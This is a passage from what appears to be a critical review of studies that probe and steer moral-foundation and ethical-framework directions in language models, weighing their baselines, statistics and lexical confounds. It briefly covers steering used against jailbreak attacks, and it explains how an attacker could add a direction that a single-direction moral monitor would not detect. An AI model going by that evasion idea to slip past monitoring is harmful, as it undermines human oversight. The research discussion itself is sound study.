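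Loyalty and authority are also the closest pair in OLMo, but their cosine is only 0.33, far from a collapse. This fits the suspicion that the vignettes explain some of Yu and colleagues' result. Fairness is again slightly nearer to authority than to care. The human correlations in the first column measure how far the same people value both foundations in a pair. People can value both sanctity and authority even if texts about the two have little in common, so a mismatch with that column isn't evidence that a model represents the foundations wrongly.

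Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the individualizing and binding groups, but the test for them could not have reached statistical significance. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

More worryingly, directions for the same foundation were only weakly similar across datasets. Reblitz-Richardson also built directions from 30 of the original human-written vignettes, in the 7-billion-parameter model, and their cosines with the main dataset's directions for the same foundations ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Within the main dataset, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 when built by the same difference-in-means method. A "care" direction could thus resemble the "fairness" direction from its own dataset more than the "care" direction from another. With only five human-written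 vignettes per foundation, some of the mismatch must be noise, but dataset-specific wording and style probably contribute too.

### What a questionnaire score can show

If loyalty and authority lie so close together, steering toward loyalty should also raise the authority score. Yu and colleagues report only the score for the foundation they steered toward, even in their appendices, so a care vector that raised all five scores equally would look as successful as one that raised only care.

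A general tendency to agree would raise every score, and could also explain the leftward shift on the Wahl-O-Mat. Vocabulary is another possible cause, since a vector that makes the model respond more strongly to words like "family" and "country" could raise its ratings of loyalty statements without changing its values. Reverse-worded statements, such as one in praise of leaving a group that has gone wrong, would help test for both causes, because steering toward loyalty itself should lower agreement with them.

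Yu and colleagues' best evidence against general agreement comes from a separate experiment with a vector for care minus authority. They chose its layer by the difference between the care and authority scores, which cancels any rise common to both. They then gave the models a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values and subtracted each model's average rating from its answers. Steering toward care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity. Across six outcomes in each of 14 models, 76% of the 84 results moved in the predicted direction. All six moved as predicted in eight models, but all six moved the wrong way in the base version of Mistral-7B. On a single question about political ideology, only four models moved in the predicted direction.

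Steering success alone is weak evidence of what a vector represents. Abootorabi and colleagues compared several ways of building vectors for 20 values, which Schwartz's theory arranges in a circle with compatible values adjacent and opposing values across from each other. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model, vectors from contrastive activation addition partly reproduced the circle. The rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and those in the theory was 0.46. Vectors trained directly to produce the desired output steered about as well, but their correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12. After instruction tuning, the correlation for contrastive activation addition fell to 0.24.

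### Persona prompts and single-pair steering in Norwegian

Andersen and Dichas do report off-target scores. They gave six open-weight models a Norwegian version of the older 30-item questionnaire, which scores each foundation from 6 to 36. They compared persona prompts with activation addition using a single pair of sentences. For loyalty, one sentence professes deep loyalty to family, group and country, and the other admits to betraying them without hesitation.

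Three models passed the attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer. The table shows how vectors at layer 15 changed the scores of one of these models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B.

| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
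| Toward care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Toward the binding foundations | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

The loyalty vector raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised purity by 5.9 and authority by more than 8, so the loyalty score alone would overstate its success. General agreement can't explain the increase in loyalty, because care and fairness fell. The vector mostly made the five scores more alike, reducing the spread between the highest and lowest from 12.6 points to 3.7. In two Qwen3 models, it almost erased the differences between foundations. Steering toward betrayal also raised loyalty slightly. The vector for care and fairness lowered both of those scores and raised the other three, and the vector for the binding foundations lowered all five.

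Persona prompts worked much better. Andersen and Dichas told each model to answer as someone who cares most about protecting individuals and treating them fairly, or as someone who cares most about loyalty, institutions and tradition. They added together how much higher the binding foundations scored under the second persona and how much lower care and fairness scored. The total, out of a possible 60 points, was 33 for Gemma and 20 to 22 for the two Qwen3 models.

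This doesn't show that prompts work better than steering vectors in general. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences per vector and the same layer in every model, and they chose the steering strength on a model that later failed the attention checks. Averaging over hundreds of pairs could well work better. The personas also mention many of the things the questionnaire asks about, so a model could match the persona's words to the statements. We couldn't tell from a higher score whether the model did more than that, and the same is true with steering vectors.

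A third persona described a typical Norwegian respondent without mentioning any foundation. It reduced the distance between the models' scores and the Norwegian average by 44% to 77%, on a measure that accounts for how much people vary. But the persona's description also included a moderate moral outlook, and Gemma differed from the Norwegians mainly by rating care and fairness too highly. More moderate answers would bring it closer to people of many nationalities. Steering Gemma toward betrayal also reduced its distance from the Norwegian average by about two-thirds, simply because it flattened the scores.

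Some models' scores depend on the format of the questionnaire. Qwen3-8B had a 99% probability of passing the attention checks with the normal scale, but only about 30% when the scale was reversed so that 1 was the highest rating. It seems to have responded to the digits more than to their meaning. With the Norwegian persona, its probability of passing on the reversed scale rose to about 98%. Andersen and Dichas therefore warn that a questionnaire may not measure anything stable in some models until they are prompted to play a respondent. Yu and colleagues report no reversed-scale test.

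### Virtue against vice

Contrasting the virtue and vice sides of the same foundation avoids the problem of vignettes that only describe violations. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different team than the four political vectors. It subtracts the average hidden state for vice from the average for virtue in Llama-3.1-8B. The sentences come in pairs that start with the same situation but end differently. At an animal shelter, for example, one narrator shows compassion by volunteering and the other shows apathy by ignoring the animals.

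This design controls for topic and sentence structure but not vocabulary, because each pair had to include a word from a dictionary of moral terms, such as "compassion" or "betrayal". A probe that sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation, reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Hu and colleagues report no lexical baseline, and a classifier given only the dictionary words might do very well. The probe still confused authority with loyalty and was most confident about sanctity, as expected from the geometry in Yu and colleagues' models.

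The vectors changed the text the model wrote. GPT-5 classified each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral, and the table gives the percentage classified as virtuous.

| Vector | Steering toward vice | No steering | Steering toward virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |

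Hu and colleagues write that virtuous answers passed 85% across foundations, but fairness and loyalty did not reach that level. Loyalty reached 69% at half the strength and then declined. The effects are still large, and most appear in both directions.

GPT-5 did not judge which foundation an answer expressed, so a single vector for good against bad behaviour could produce the same table. Some examples suggest an even more general contrast between positive and negative valence. When a teacher recites the class rules, steering toward authority makes the narrator grateful for the guidance, and steering away makes the narrator storm out in anger. In an example set near a historic temple, steering away from sanctity produces disgust at the smell. Valence could account for much of this, as it could for some of the emotion results in Claude.

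Hu and colleagues looked for off-target effects inside the model by applying the ten-class probe after steering. Each vector raised the probability of its own virtue, by 0.11 for care and 0.31 for sanctity. The fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probability of authority, and all five vectors lowered the probability of sanctity's vice. When they injected the vectors and prompted the model to name the concept, it output "justice" for both fairness and authority, and "beneficence", or doing good, for sanctity.

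Hu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could make the model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Adding a single foundation's vector helped somewhat, and adding the average of all five helped about as much, as expected if most of the effect came from the component they share. An adaptive version worked better. It used the probe to detect which vices a request involved and added the corresponding virtue vectors in proportion, which cut successful attacks to 19.7% and wrongful refusals to 2%. That gain could come from intervening only when the probe detects a problem. Applying the averaged vector under the same adaptive rule would show whether the separate foundations contribute anything.

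## Probes for five ethical frameworks

Directions for the same moral foundation were only weakly similar across Reblitz-Richardson's datasets. This variation between datasets is a bigger problem when each ethical theory has its own dataset. A 2026 study trained linear probes on five such datasets in six models, and the researchers took the results as evidence that models represent the theories differently. Their later checks showed that the probes depended partly on wording.

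### What the ETHICS labels record

The datasets are the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021.

| Part | What the label records | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether an act is clearly wrong by ordinary standards | Is this morally acceptable? |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Should this scenario occur? |
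| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently is a good one | Is this scenario just? |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character's behaviour shows a given trait | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Which is preferable? |

Every prompt ends with a choice between (A) and (B), and no prompt names an ethical theory. The researchers wanted to know what the model represents on its own, and they argue that naming a theory would instead test whether it follows instructions.

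The smallest model was the base version of Gemma-3-4B. Three models had 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen-2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and the largest were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. For each dataset and layer, the researchers trained a separate probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

Each probe therefore learns to distinguish correct from incorrect answers within one dataset. It never has to distinguish one theory from another, and choosing the correct label seldom requires a theory. A Kantian and a utilitarian would agree that a picnic is more pleasant in the sun than in the rain, and that "it's Tuesday" is a bad excuse for not returning a book. In the virtue questions, the correct answer can be a vice, such as "cowardly" for a coward, so a probe could do well by matching behaviour to the meaning of trait words, without distinguishing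 right from wrong.

### High accuracy and its baselines

In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Accuracy in the smaller models peaked between roughly 83% and 93%. The probes were generally most accurate for virtue and least accurate for utilitarianism, which might suggest that models represent virtue more clearly.

The two figures have different baselines, though. In ETHICS, the answer to only one in five virtue questions is "yes", so a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 80% of the time. For utilitarianism, the researchers randomised which scenario came first, so guessing is right 50% of the time. If the virtue test set kept the original proportions, the virtue probe made three quarters fewer errors than its baseline, which is fairly close to the utilitarianism probe's reduction of about two thirds.

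### Uneven transfer between datasets

The researchers then tested each probe on the other datasets, using a layer about 65% of the way through each model, where transfer worked best. The deontology probe reached 67% accuracy on virtue questions, but the commonsense probe reached only 51% on justice questions.

They argue that this rules out a simple good–bad dimension. If a model reduced all of ethics to one direction for acceptability, each probe would learn that direction and work on every dataset. They also point out that some patterns recur across model sizes. In Qwen, for example, probes trained on other datasets did badly on virtue at both 7 and 72 billion parameters.

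But a model with only one direction for acceptability could produce the same results, because not all the labels concern acceptability. That direction can't show whether a trait such as "cowardly" fits a character, and it can't be applied to a pair of scenarios in the same way as to a single act. The tasks themselves therefore give us reason to expect poor transfer to virtue or utilitarianism.

Cues peculiar to one dataset can also make transfer asymmetric, even when both datasets share a single moral direction. Suppose right and wrong examples differ by 1 unit of acceptability in both datasets. In the second dataset, the wrong examples also tend to be absurd, which adds a difference of 3 units in a perpendicular direction. Let random variation have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best probe for the first dataset points along (1, 0), and the best probe for the second points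 along (1, 3). With the cut-off midway between the averages for right and wrong examples, the first probe classifies 69% of the second dataset correctly, but the second probe classifies only 56% of the first correctly.

The researchers reply that surface cues would transfer uniformly, and that artefacts of a single model would not recur across four model families. But only cues that all the datasets share would transfer uniformly. Recurrence across models also doesn't rule out artefacts of the datasets, since the researchers used the same datasets for every model.

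A change of template can also make transfer fail even when the probe's direction still works. The probes stayed confident on unfamiliar datasets even when they were often wrong, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy above 0.4 in some cases. If the justice template moved all the hidden states to one side of the commonsense probe's cut-off, the probe would confidently give the same answer every time and be right about half the time, even if its direction ranked the justice scenarios perfectly. A ranking score like the one Khan and colleagues used for emotions doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it would show whether this had happened.

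The 67% on virtue may not be a success either. One in five of the correct answers is "yes", so a probe that ignored the text and answered "no" 78% of the time would also score 67%. Without the label proportions or a ranking score, it is hard to say whether any ethical information transferred from deontology to virtue.

### When two probes disagree

The researchers also asked whether a model is less consistent when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. Write p_d and p_u for the probabilities that the two probes give to the positive label. A probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, and the conflict score is

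C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

C is high only when both probes are confident and disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give a difference of 0.85 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, so C is 0.68.

The researchers sampled ten answers from each model for every scenario with high or low conflict and computed their entropy, which is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when they split evenly. Conflict and entropy correlated at 0.36 in Mistral, 0.29 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.32 in Llama. Conflict thus accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. It probably accounts for less among ordinary scenarios, because choosing scenarios from the two ends of the scale tends to inflate a correlation.

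The researchers initially suggested that competing ethical representations make the model waver. They later acknowledged that hard or ambiguous scenarios could cause both the wavering and the disagreement between probes, and they had not controlled for difficulty. Also, no scenario belongs to both the deontology and the utilitarianism dataset, so at least one probe is always applied to scenarios from outside its own dataset, where the study had found probes to be confidently wrong. A high conflict score may therefore reflect only an error by one of the probes.

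In Llama, nearly half the scenarios had no conflict. The researchers suggest that heavy alignment training may have partly merged the two theories into a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. Such a distinction would be close to the single dimension that the transfer results were supposed to rule out.

### Paraphrases and steering

After submitting the paper, the researchers reworded test scenarios without changing their meaning. Each probe's predictions on the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. The researchers concluded that the probes rely partly on wording specific to ETHICS, and that this qualifies every claim about "ethical framework representations" in the paper.

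This check is more informative than the transfer test because it changes only the wording, not the task or the correct answer. Retraining the probes on resampled data had given similar conflict scores (correlation about 0.76), but the dataset's wording was the same each time, so this stability doesn't show that the probes avoid lexical cues. The researchers don't report the probes' accuracy on the paraphrases, so we can't tell how much of the original 84% or 95% remains. Xu and Sun note that the moral probes in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study based partly on ETHICS, also generalise only partly to new phrasings.

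The researchers also added the probe directions to the models' hidden states. This changed how often a model preferred option A to option B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. They took this as further evidence that the probes capture the structure of the task.

The answer format makes this plausible. In the utilitarianism data, the label is 1 when the more pleasant scenario is A and 0 when it is B. Randomising the order stops a probe from succeeding by always predicting A, but the label still encodes the correct letter. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may already contain the letter the model is about to choose. A probe could read that letter and be about as accurate as the model, and steering along the probe's direction would then change the letter.

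However, accuracy is a poor measure of whether such a direction matters. Suppose a model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly when the answer is A and 40 of 50 when it is B. A constant push toward A might raise the first number to 48 and lower the second to 28, so accuracy would fall from 80% to 76%. Accuracy would also fall if a direction for moral approval were applied equally to every question, because the model would approve of bad acts as well as good ones. The shift toward one letter is therefore more informative than the failure to improve accuracy. Swapping the letters would help to separate the two explanations, because a direction for approval should favour the approving answer whichever letter marks it, while a direction for the letter A should still favour A.

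The researchers still defend their findings about uneven transfer, how accuracy changes across layers, and the overlap between datasets, arguing that these descriptions don't depend on the probes being causal. That is reasonable if the findings describe probes trained on ETHICS. Calling them properties of the model's ethical frameworks requires evidence that the probes detect those frameworks, and the paraphrase test counts against this.

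### Information a model holds but does not use

A direction can predict a label well without affecting the model's answer, as with the least-squares probe for birth years. Later layers may not use the part of the hidden state that the probe reads.

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) reports a case like this in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers described each of 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in both sympathetic and condemning terms. They then measured how much the framing changed the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" in the model's judgment.

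| Gemma-3-4B | Probe accuracy for framing | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 92% | +0.04 |
| Instruction-tuned | 97% | +12.18 |

The framing was almost equally easy to decode before and after instruction tuning, but it changed the judgments only after tuning. To test for a causal effect in the tuned model, the researchers copied the final-token hidden state at layer 20 from one version of a dilemma into the model's run on the other. Copying from the condemning version recovered 89% of the difference between the two judgments, and from the sympathetic version 52%. These figures exclude 17 dilemmas on which the framing made little difference.

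The framing probes may also depend on vocabulary. They were at least 85% accurate at every layer, including the earliest, which suggests that emotive words reveal much of the framing. The pretrained model may therefore have represented those words without representing any moral evaluation of the event. It may also have had no clear tendency to treat the prompt as a request for judgment. In either case, the probe's 92% accuracy is not evidence of what drives the answer.

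### A shared endorsement subspace

Intervention studies can test whether directions for different theories have different effects. *Ethical Frameworks in LLMs Route Through a Shared Endorsement Subspace*, a 2026 workshop paper by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, covers eleven models and six moral systems. According to Xu and Sun, the directions came from contrasts between frameworks, yet they could substitute for one another in interventions. Their effects passed through a shared subspace of a few dimensions, which the paper relates to endorsement, or how favourably the model judges something.

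*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports the same structure in 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each moral system has its own direction within the subspace, but one system's direction can largely substitute for another's, with results that vary by target system. The findings are similar enough to the workshop paper's that both papers may come from the same project, so this one shouldn't count as an independent replication.

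Two distinct directions can have the same effect on a model's verdict. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional subspace controls approval, and two theories have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so a probe could easily distinguish them, but adding either one raises approval by 1. If only approval affects the verdict, adding either direction changes it in the same way. Uneven transfer between probes could also occur in this case, so it doesn't show that a model uses different theories to reach its judgments.

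The same example explains a warning in the paper's abstract about defences that monitor a single moral direction. If an attacker added (1, −1), a monitor for (1, 1) would detect nothing, even though the model's approval would have changed just as much.

Surprisingly, the substitution occurs even with between-framework contrasts, which should cancel what the theories share. But if a model approves more of the deontological texts than of the utilitarian ones, that difference in approval becomes part of the vector. Matching the two sets of texts for how strongly the model approves of them would reduce this problem.

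According to the abstract, steering along moral directions changes endorsement and the emphasis on particular theories at comparable rates, and the model continues to reason with several theories. A change in verdicts therefore doesn't by itself show that a vector has made a model more Kantian. Xu and Sun likewise found that vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning were interchangeable for free-text answers.

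According to the abstract, the subspace is already present in pretrained models and changes mainly during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than during later training on people's preferences. This fits the results from Gemma-3-4B, where the framing was decodable before instruction tuning but affected the judgment only afterwards. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how completely one theory's direction can replace another's.

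## Rule-framed and consequence-framed moral questions

None of the ETHICS probes had to distinguish between kinds of moral reasoning. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Eugenie Shi came closer to this by training a probe to distinguish moral questions framed around rules from those framed around an action's effects. The design is more careful than most, and the resulting direction can be used both to detect the framing and to change a model's verdicts. But the probe did worse than a list of keywords on newly worded questions.

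### Framing crossed with verdict

Shi took scenarios from ETHICS and two similar benchmarks, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, and added rule-framed and consequence-framed questions. The correct verdict for each question is either permissive (the action is acceptable) or prohibitive. The table shows the main templates and the number of training questions in each cell.

| Framing | Template | Permissive | Prohibitive |
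|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable? | 180 | 180 |
| Consequence | Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable? | 180 | 180 |

The equal cells matter because, if most rule-framed questions had the answer "unacceptable", a probe for framing could succeed by detecting the verdict instead.

The two framings still differ in more than the kind of reasoning they ask for. The rule question states the relevant norm, for example that you should be careful around animals you don't know, while the consequence question mentions outcomes without specifying them. A vector built from this contrast may therefore partly represent whether the question gives a reason.

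### Two directions instead of one

Shi trained two linear probes, one for framing and one for verdict, on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes' weights, rescaled to the original hidden states, give a framing direction and a verdict direction. The table shows how projections onto these directions correlate with the labels and with each other at the layer Shi selected for each model.

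| Model | Framing direction and framing | Framing direction and verdict | Verdict direction and verdict | The two projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.02 |

These figures rule out a simple account in which the model has a single scale from lenient to strict, and both rule framing and prohibition move a question toward the strict end. If the two contributed equally, framing and verdict would each correlate at about 0.71 with a question's position on that scale, and no direction would correlate at 0.90 with one and 0.03 with the other.

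A detector for the word "outcomes" would pass the same test. The word appears in consequence-framed questions whether or not the action is acceptable, so the detector would distinguish the two framings almost perfectly, regardless of the verdict. Crossing framing with verdict removes the correlation between them, but not the one between framing and wording.

Shi also calls the directions orthogonal, but the study reports correlations between projections, not the cosine between the directions. Two directions can have uncorrelated projections without being at right angles.

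The correlations come from the training questions, so overfitting probably inflates them, as it may have done with Braun's classifiers. Qwen's framing and verdict probes both scored 100% on 240 held-out questions, which is better evidence.

That result is suspiciously good if the probe is reading the verdict. Qwen answered only about 61% of the questions correctly, and the ETHICS probes in models of similar size did less well than this one. It seems more likely that the probe found some cue in how the dataset was built than that Qwen represents every correct verdict by layer 10 and then gives the wrong answer four times out of ten.

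### Thirty-two new questions

To test whether the framing probe depends on the templates, Shi wrote 32 questions with new wording, half on moral and half on legal subjects. In one scenario, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and two patients who need it, a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. The rule-framed version includes a requirement to follow the first-come-first-served rule. The consequence-framed version includes the fact that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life. The question in both versions is whether it is acceptable to give the drug to the older patient.

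Shi compared the probe with three lexical baselines. Two are classifiers trained on weighted word counts, one using single words and the other also using pairs of adjacent words. The third is a hand-written detector for words typical of each framing.

| Classifier | Original templates | New phrasings | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 |
| Word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 |
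| Probe on hidden states | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 |
| Keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 |

The perfect scores in the first column show that the original test can't distinguish a probe for reasoning style from a probe for wording, because counting words is enough to get every question right.

On the new phrasings, the probe's 19 correct answers are not distinguishable from chance. Tossing a coin for each question would give 19 or more correct answers about 19% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy runs from roughly 42% to 74%. Only the keyword detector, with 24 correct answers, clearly beat chance. Coin tosses would do at least that well less than 0.5% of the time.

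The probe beats the strongest word-count classifier, the one with single words, by 0.094, or three questions. Shi reports this lead as 0.156, but that is the probe's lead over the weaker classifier with word pairs.

Shi's 32 questions are too few to show whether probes for moral framing clearly outperform word counts, as probes still did on the misleadingly worded requests in *Structured but Silent*. With as many items as that test had, an accuracy of 59% would be clearly above chance.

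The keyword detector had an advantage because the person who wrote it knew which words to look for. Some of those words were bound to remain after the rewriting, since any question has to indicate its framing. The detector's better performance doesn't prove that the probe merely counts words. But a probe that had learned the difference between rules and consequences shouldn't have much trouble with the doctor's dilemma, where one question mentions a rule and the other mentions years of life.

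Shi found that most of the probe's errors occurred when the two framings opened with similar phrases or when the scenario itself contained explicitly normative language. The doctor's dilemma is an example of the first case, as both of its questions start with "Given that", and "Given" marks a rule in the main templates.

### The source with a shared opening

In another test, Shi trained the framing probe on three sources and tested it on 60 questions from the fourth. Accuracy was 100% on Social Chemistry 101 and the commonsense part of ETHICS, 90% on Moral Stories, and 51.7% (31 of 60) on the deontology part of ETHICS.

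Shi attributes the failure to the wording of the questions. In the deontology questions, both framings open with "Given that" and an excuse, such as the towels being itchy, and they differ only at the end. This is plausible, but it suggests that the probe relied on the openings in the other sources. Shi's average of 96.7% for the three successes excludes deontology, the one source where the usual openings couldn't help.

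Another problem is that neither version of the deontology questions asks about outcomes. The rule version asks whether the excuse justifies setting aside a moral rule, and the consequence version asks whether the circumstances make the action acceptable despite a general prohibition. Even a perfect detector of consequence-based reasoning might score 50% on these questions, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model represents such reasoning.

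Shi argues that the direction is nevertheless present in the deontology questions, because the direction learned without them has a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the one learned from all four sources. The two directions were learned from mostly the same data, so their cosine similarity would be high whether or not the direction worked on deontology questions.

The framings are also unevenly distributed within each source, although the totals balance. If, say, 80% of the questions from one benchmark were rule-framed, a probe could score well by recognising that benchmark's style. The imbalance is surprising because the study describes pairing each scenario with both questions, which would have balanced each source if every pair had stayed in the final dataset. The tests on held-out sources reduce the worry about benchmark style, but a probe could still do well on an unfamiliar source by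 recognising a familiar template.

### The signs in the steering results

To test whether the framing direction affects answers, Shi added it to Qwen's hidden state at the last token and measured the log-odds of acceptance ("Acceptable" or "Yes") against rejection ("Unacceptable" or "No"). At the highest strength, 60, the added vector was about 14% as long as a typical hidden state.

The table shows the main results alongside the layer 10 results from a second experiment, which repeated the steering at ten different layers. The main experiment also used layer 10.

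| Type of question | Strength in main experiment | Shift in main experiment | Shift at +60 in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, permissive | +60 | +2.03 | −1.08 |
| Rule, prohibitive | +60 | +2.88 | −0.08 |
| Consequence, permissive | −60 | −0.64 | +0.92 |
| Consequence, prohibitive | −60 | −1.38 | +1.21 |

In the main results, Shi steered rule-framed and consequence-framed questions in opposite directions. Positive steering raised acceptance for the rule-framed questions, and negative steering lowered it for the consequence-framed ones. We would expect this from a vector that makes Qwen more accepting in general, so these results don't show that the same steering has opposite effects on the two kinds of question. Elsewhere, Shi states that positive steering raises acceptance in all four cells. The main results are compatible with this but only test it in two.

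In the second experiment, acceptance of rule-framed questions fell instead of rising, even though the direction, layer and strength were the same. Shi doesn't explain the difference. Another reported figure, an average rise of 2.24 in acceptance of permissive questions under positive steering, is consistent with the main results but not with the second experiment, where the average is close to zero.

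If the main results are right, the "framing" direction is largely a push toward acceptance, but if the second experiment is right, the direction affects rule-framed and consequence-framed questions differently. In all ten layers, permissive questions about consequences moved 1.9 to 2.9 further toward acceptance than permissive questions about rules.

Even the meaning of the positive direction is unclear. Shi says in one place that positive steering moves the model toward the consequence framing, but in another attributes the general rise in acceptance to a learned association between rule framing and permissive verdicts. If the first claim is right, that association can't explain the rise.

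The verdict direction affects verdicts less than its name suggests. At strength +60, it raised acceptance of permissive rule-framed questions by 1.11, about half as much as the framing direction did. It lowered acceptance of permissive consequence-framed questions by 0.41. The two directions are clearly separate when read, but adding either one changes the verdict, much like the directions in the shared endorsement subspace.

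Steering also raised Qwen's accuracy on the 240 questions from 61.3% to 65.0%, a gain of nine correct answers. Eight of the nine came from permissive consequence-framed questions. Qwen had wrongly answered "unacceptable" to most of those questions before steering, so a general shift toward judging actions acceptable could explain nearly all of the gain.

### Comparisons for the steering effect

At strength 40, the framing direction changed the log-odds by an average of 1.72 in absolute value. Two random vectors of the same length changed them by 0.78 and 0.64, so Shi describes the direction as about 2.3 times as effective. Two vectors are too few to show much about how random effects vary. If the framing direction were random, it would have a one-in-three chance of having the largest effect of the three.

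A more useful comparison would be a direction built from non-moral questions that start with "Given" or "Considering", on topics such as cooking or travel, because these questions would share some of the templates' wording.

Shi also rewrote 60 consequence-framed questions as rule-framed ones, which changed acceptance by about as much as steering did. This is some evidence that the steering effect isn't trivially small. But steering with the verdict direction also matched the effect of rewriting, so matching it doesn't show that a direction represents the framing.

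Acceptance may also depend on how readily a model says "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked about each of 218 dilemmas in two ways, so that "no" led to opposite outcomes. In one dilemma, the first version asks whether you would have a friend put down an injured deer, and the second asks whether you would stop a friend who is about to do it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Shi found the two directions, answered "no" to both versions in 49% of cases and "yes" to both in 5%.

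A vector that merely made "no" less likely would look like a vector for permissiveness on Shi's measure. Also asking "Is this action unacceptable?" would help tell the two apart, because a more permissive model should answer "yes" to that question less often.

### Ten conflict pairs

Twenty of the 32 new questions form ten pairs like the doctor's dilemma, in which the two framings have opposite correct answers. On the rule-framed questions, steering at +60 raised Qwen's accuracy from four out of ten to seven. On the consequence-framed questions, no answer changed, so accuracy stayed at eight out of ten, although the log-odds of acceptance rose by an average of 2.61.

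A general push toward acceptance could explain why only the rule-framed answers changed. Shi argues that such a push would have changed answers in both groups, so the direction must act on the framing. But Shi also suggests that the consequence-framed answers didn't change because Qwen was already very confident in them. A general push would also leave very confident answers unchanged, as with the locked answers on the Wahl-O-Mat.

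The sample is also too small to support the argument. If steering were equally likely to change answers in both groups, all three changes would still fall in the same group about 21% of the time. Shi acknowledges the small sample and treats this result as suggestive.

### Removing the directions and looking for them elsewhere

Shi tested whether Qwen's judgments normally depend on the framing and verdict directions by ablating them (deleting them from the hidden states) at layer 10. This had almost no selective effect on the judgments.

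Shi suggests that the model stores the same information in several places, which is possible because later layers can retrieve the words of the question again from earlier tokens. It is equally possible that Qwen doesn't use these directions when it answers normally. Shi claims only that the directions are sufficient to change judgments, which is the right conclusion from the steering results.

A third test gives weaker evidence of independence than its reported p-value suggests. If the two directions act separately, adding one at layer 5 and the other at layer 10 should have much the same effect in either order. The order made less difference than it did for most random pairs, but for about 8 in 100 random pairs it made as little difference or less. Shi reports a p-value below 0.0001, but about 0.08 would fit that ranking better.

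The most direct test of moral reasoning used neutral prompts, which don't mention rules or consequences. If the framing direction represented a way of reasoning, its activation on these prompts should predict whether the model appeals to rules or to outcomes. The correlation was −0.056 (p = 0.79). These values imply a sample of about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, there is no evidence that the direction is related to how the model reasons when the prompt doesn't supply a framing.

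For these reasons, Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning in the question, and avoids the words "deontological" and "utilitarian". Those theories have commitments that the questions never test, such as whether a rule could hold for everyone or how to add up welfare across people. In Shi's words, such a model has distinguished "two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Even the claim about style goes slightly beyond the evidence if "style" means more than the wording of the templates.

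### Modal words and obligation

A rule-framing vector may encode the presence of words such as "must" and "should". In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether everyday sentences, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", were deontic, meaning that they express an obligation. For example, "I play with the boy's cars" became "I must play with the boy's cars". The table gives the share of everyday sentences that four of the models classified as deontic.

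| Model | No modal word | With modal word | With negated modal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2% | 88% | 92% |

The models also missed obligations stated without a modal word. GPT-4o classified 6% of sentences based on the deontology part of ETHICS as deontic when they had no modal word, and 99% when they had one. One of these sentences was about a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. When Park and colleagues instead used weaker verbs such as "encourage" and "recommend", GPT-4o classified none of the sentences as deontic.

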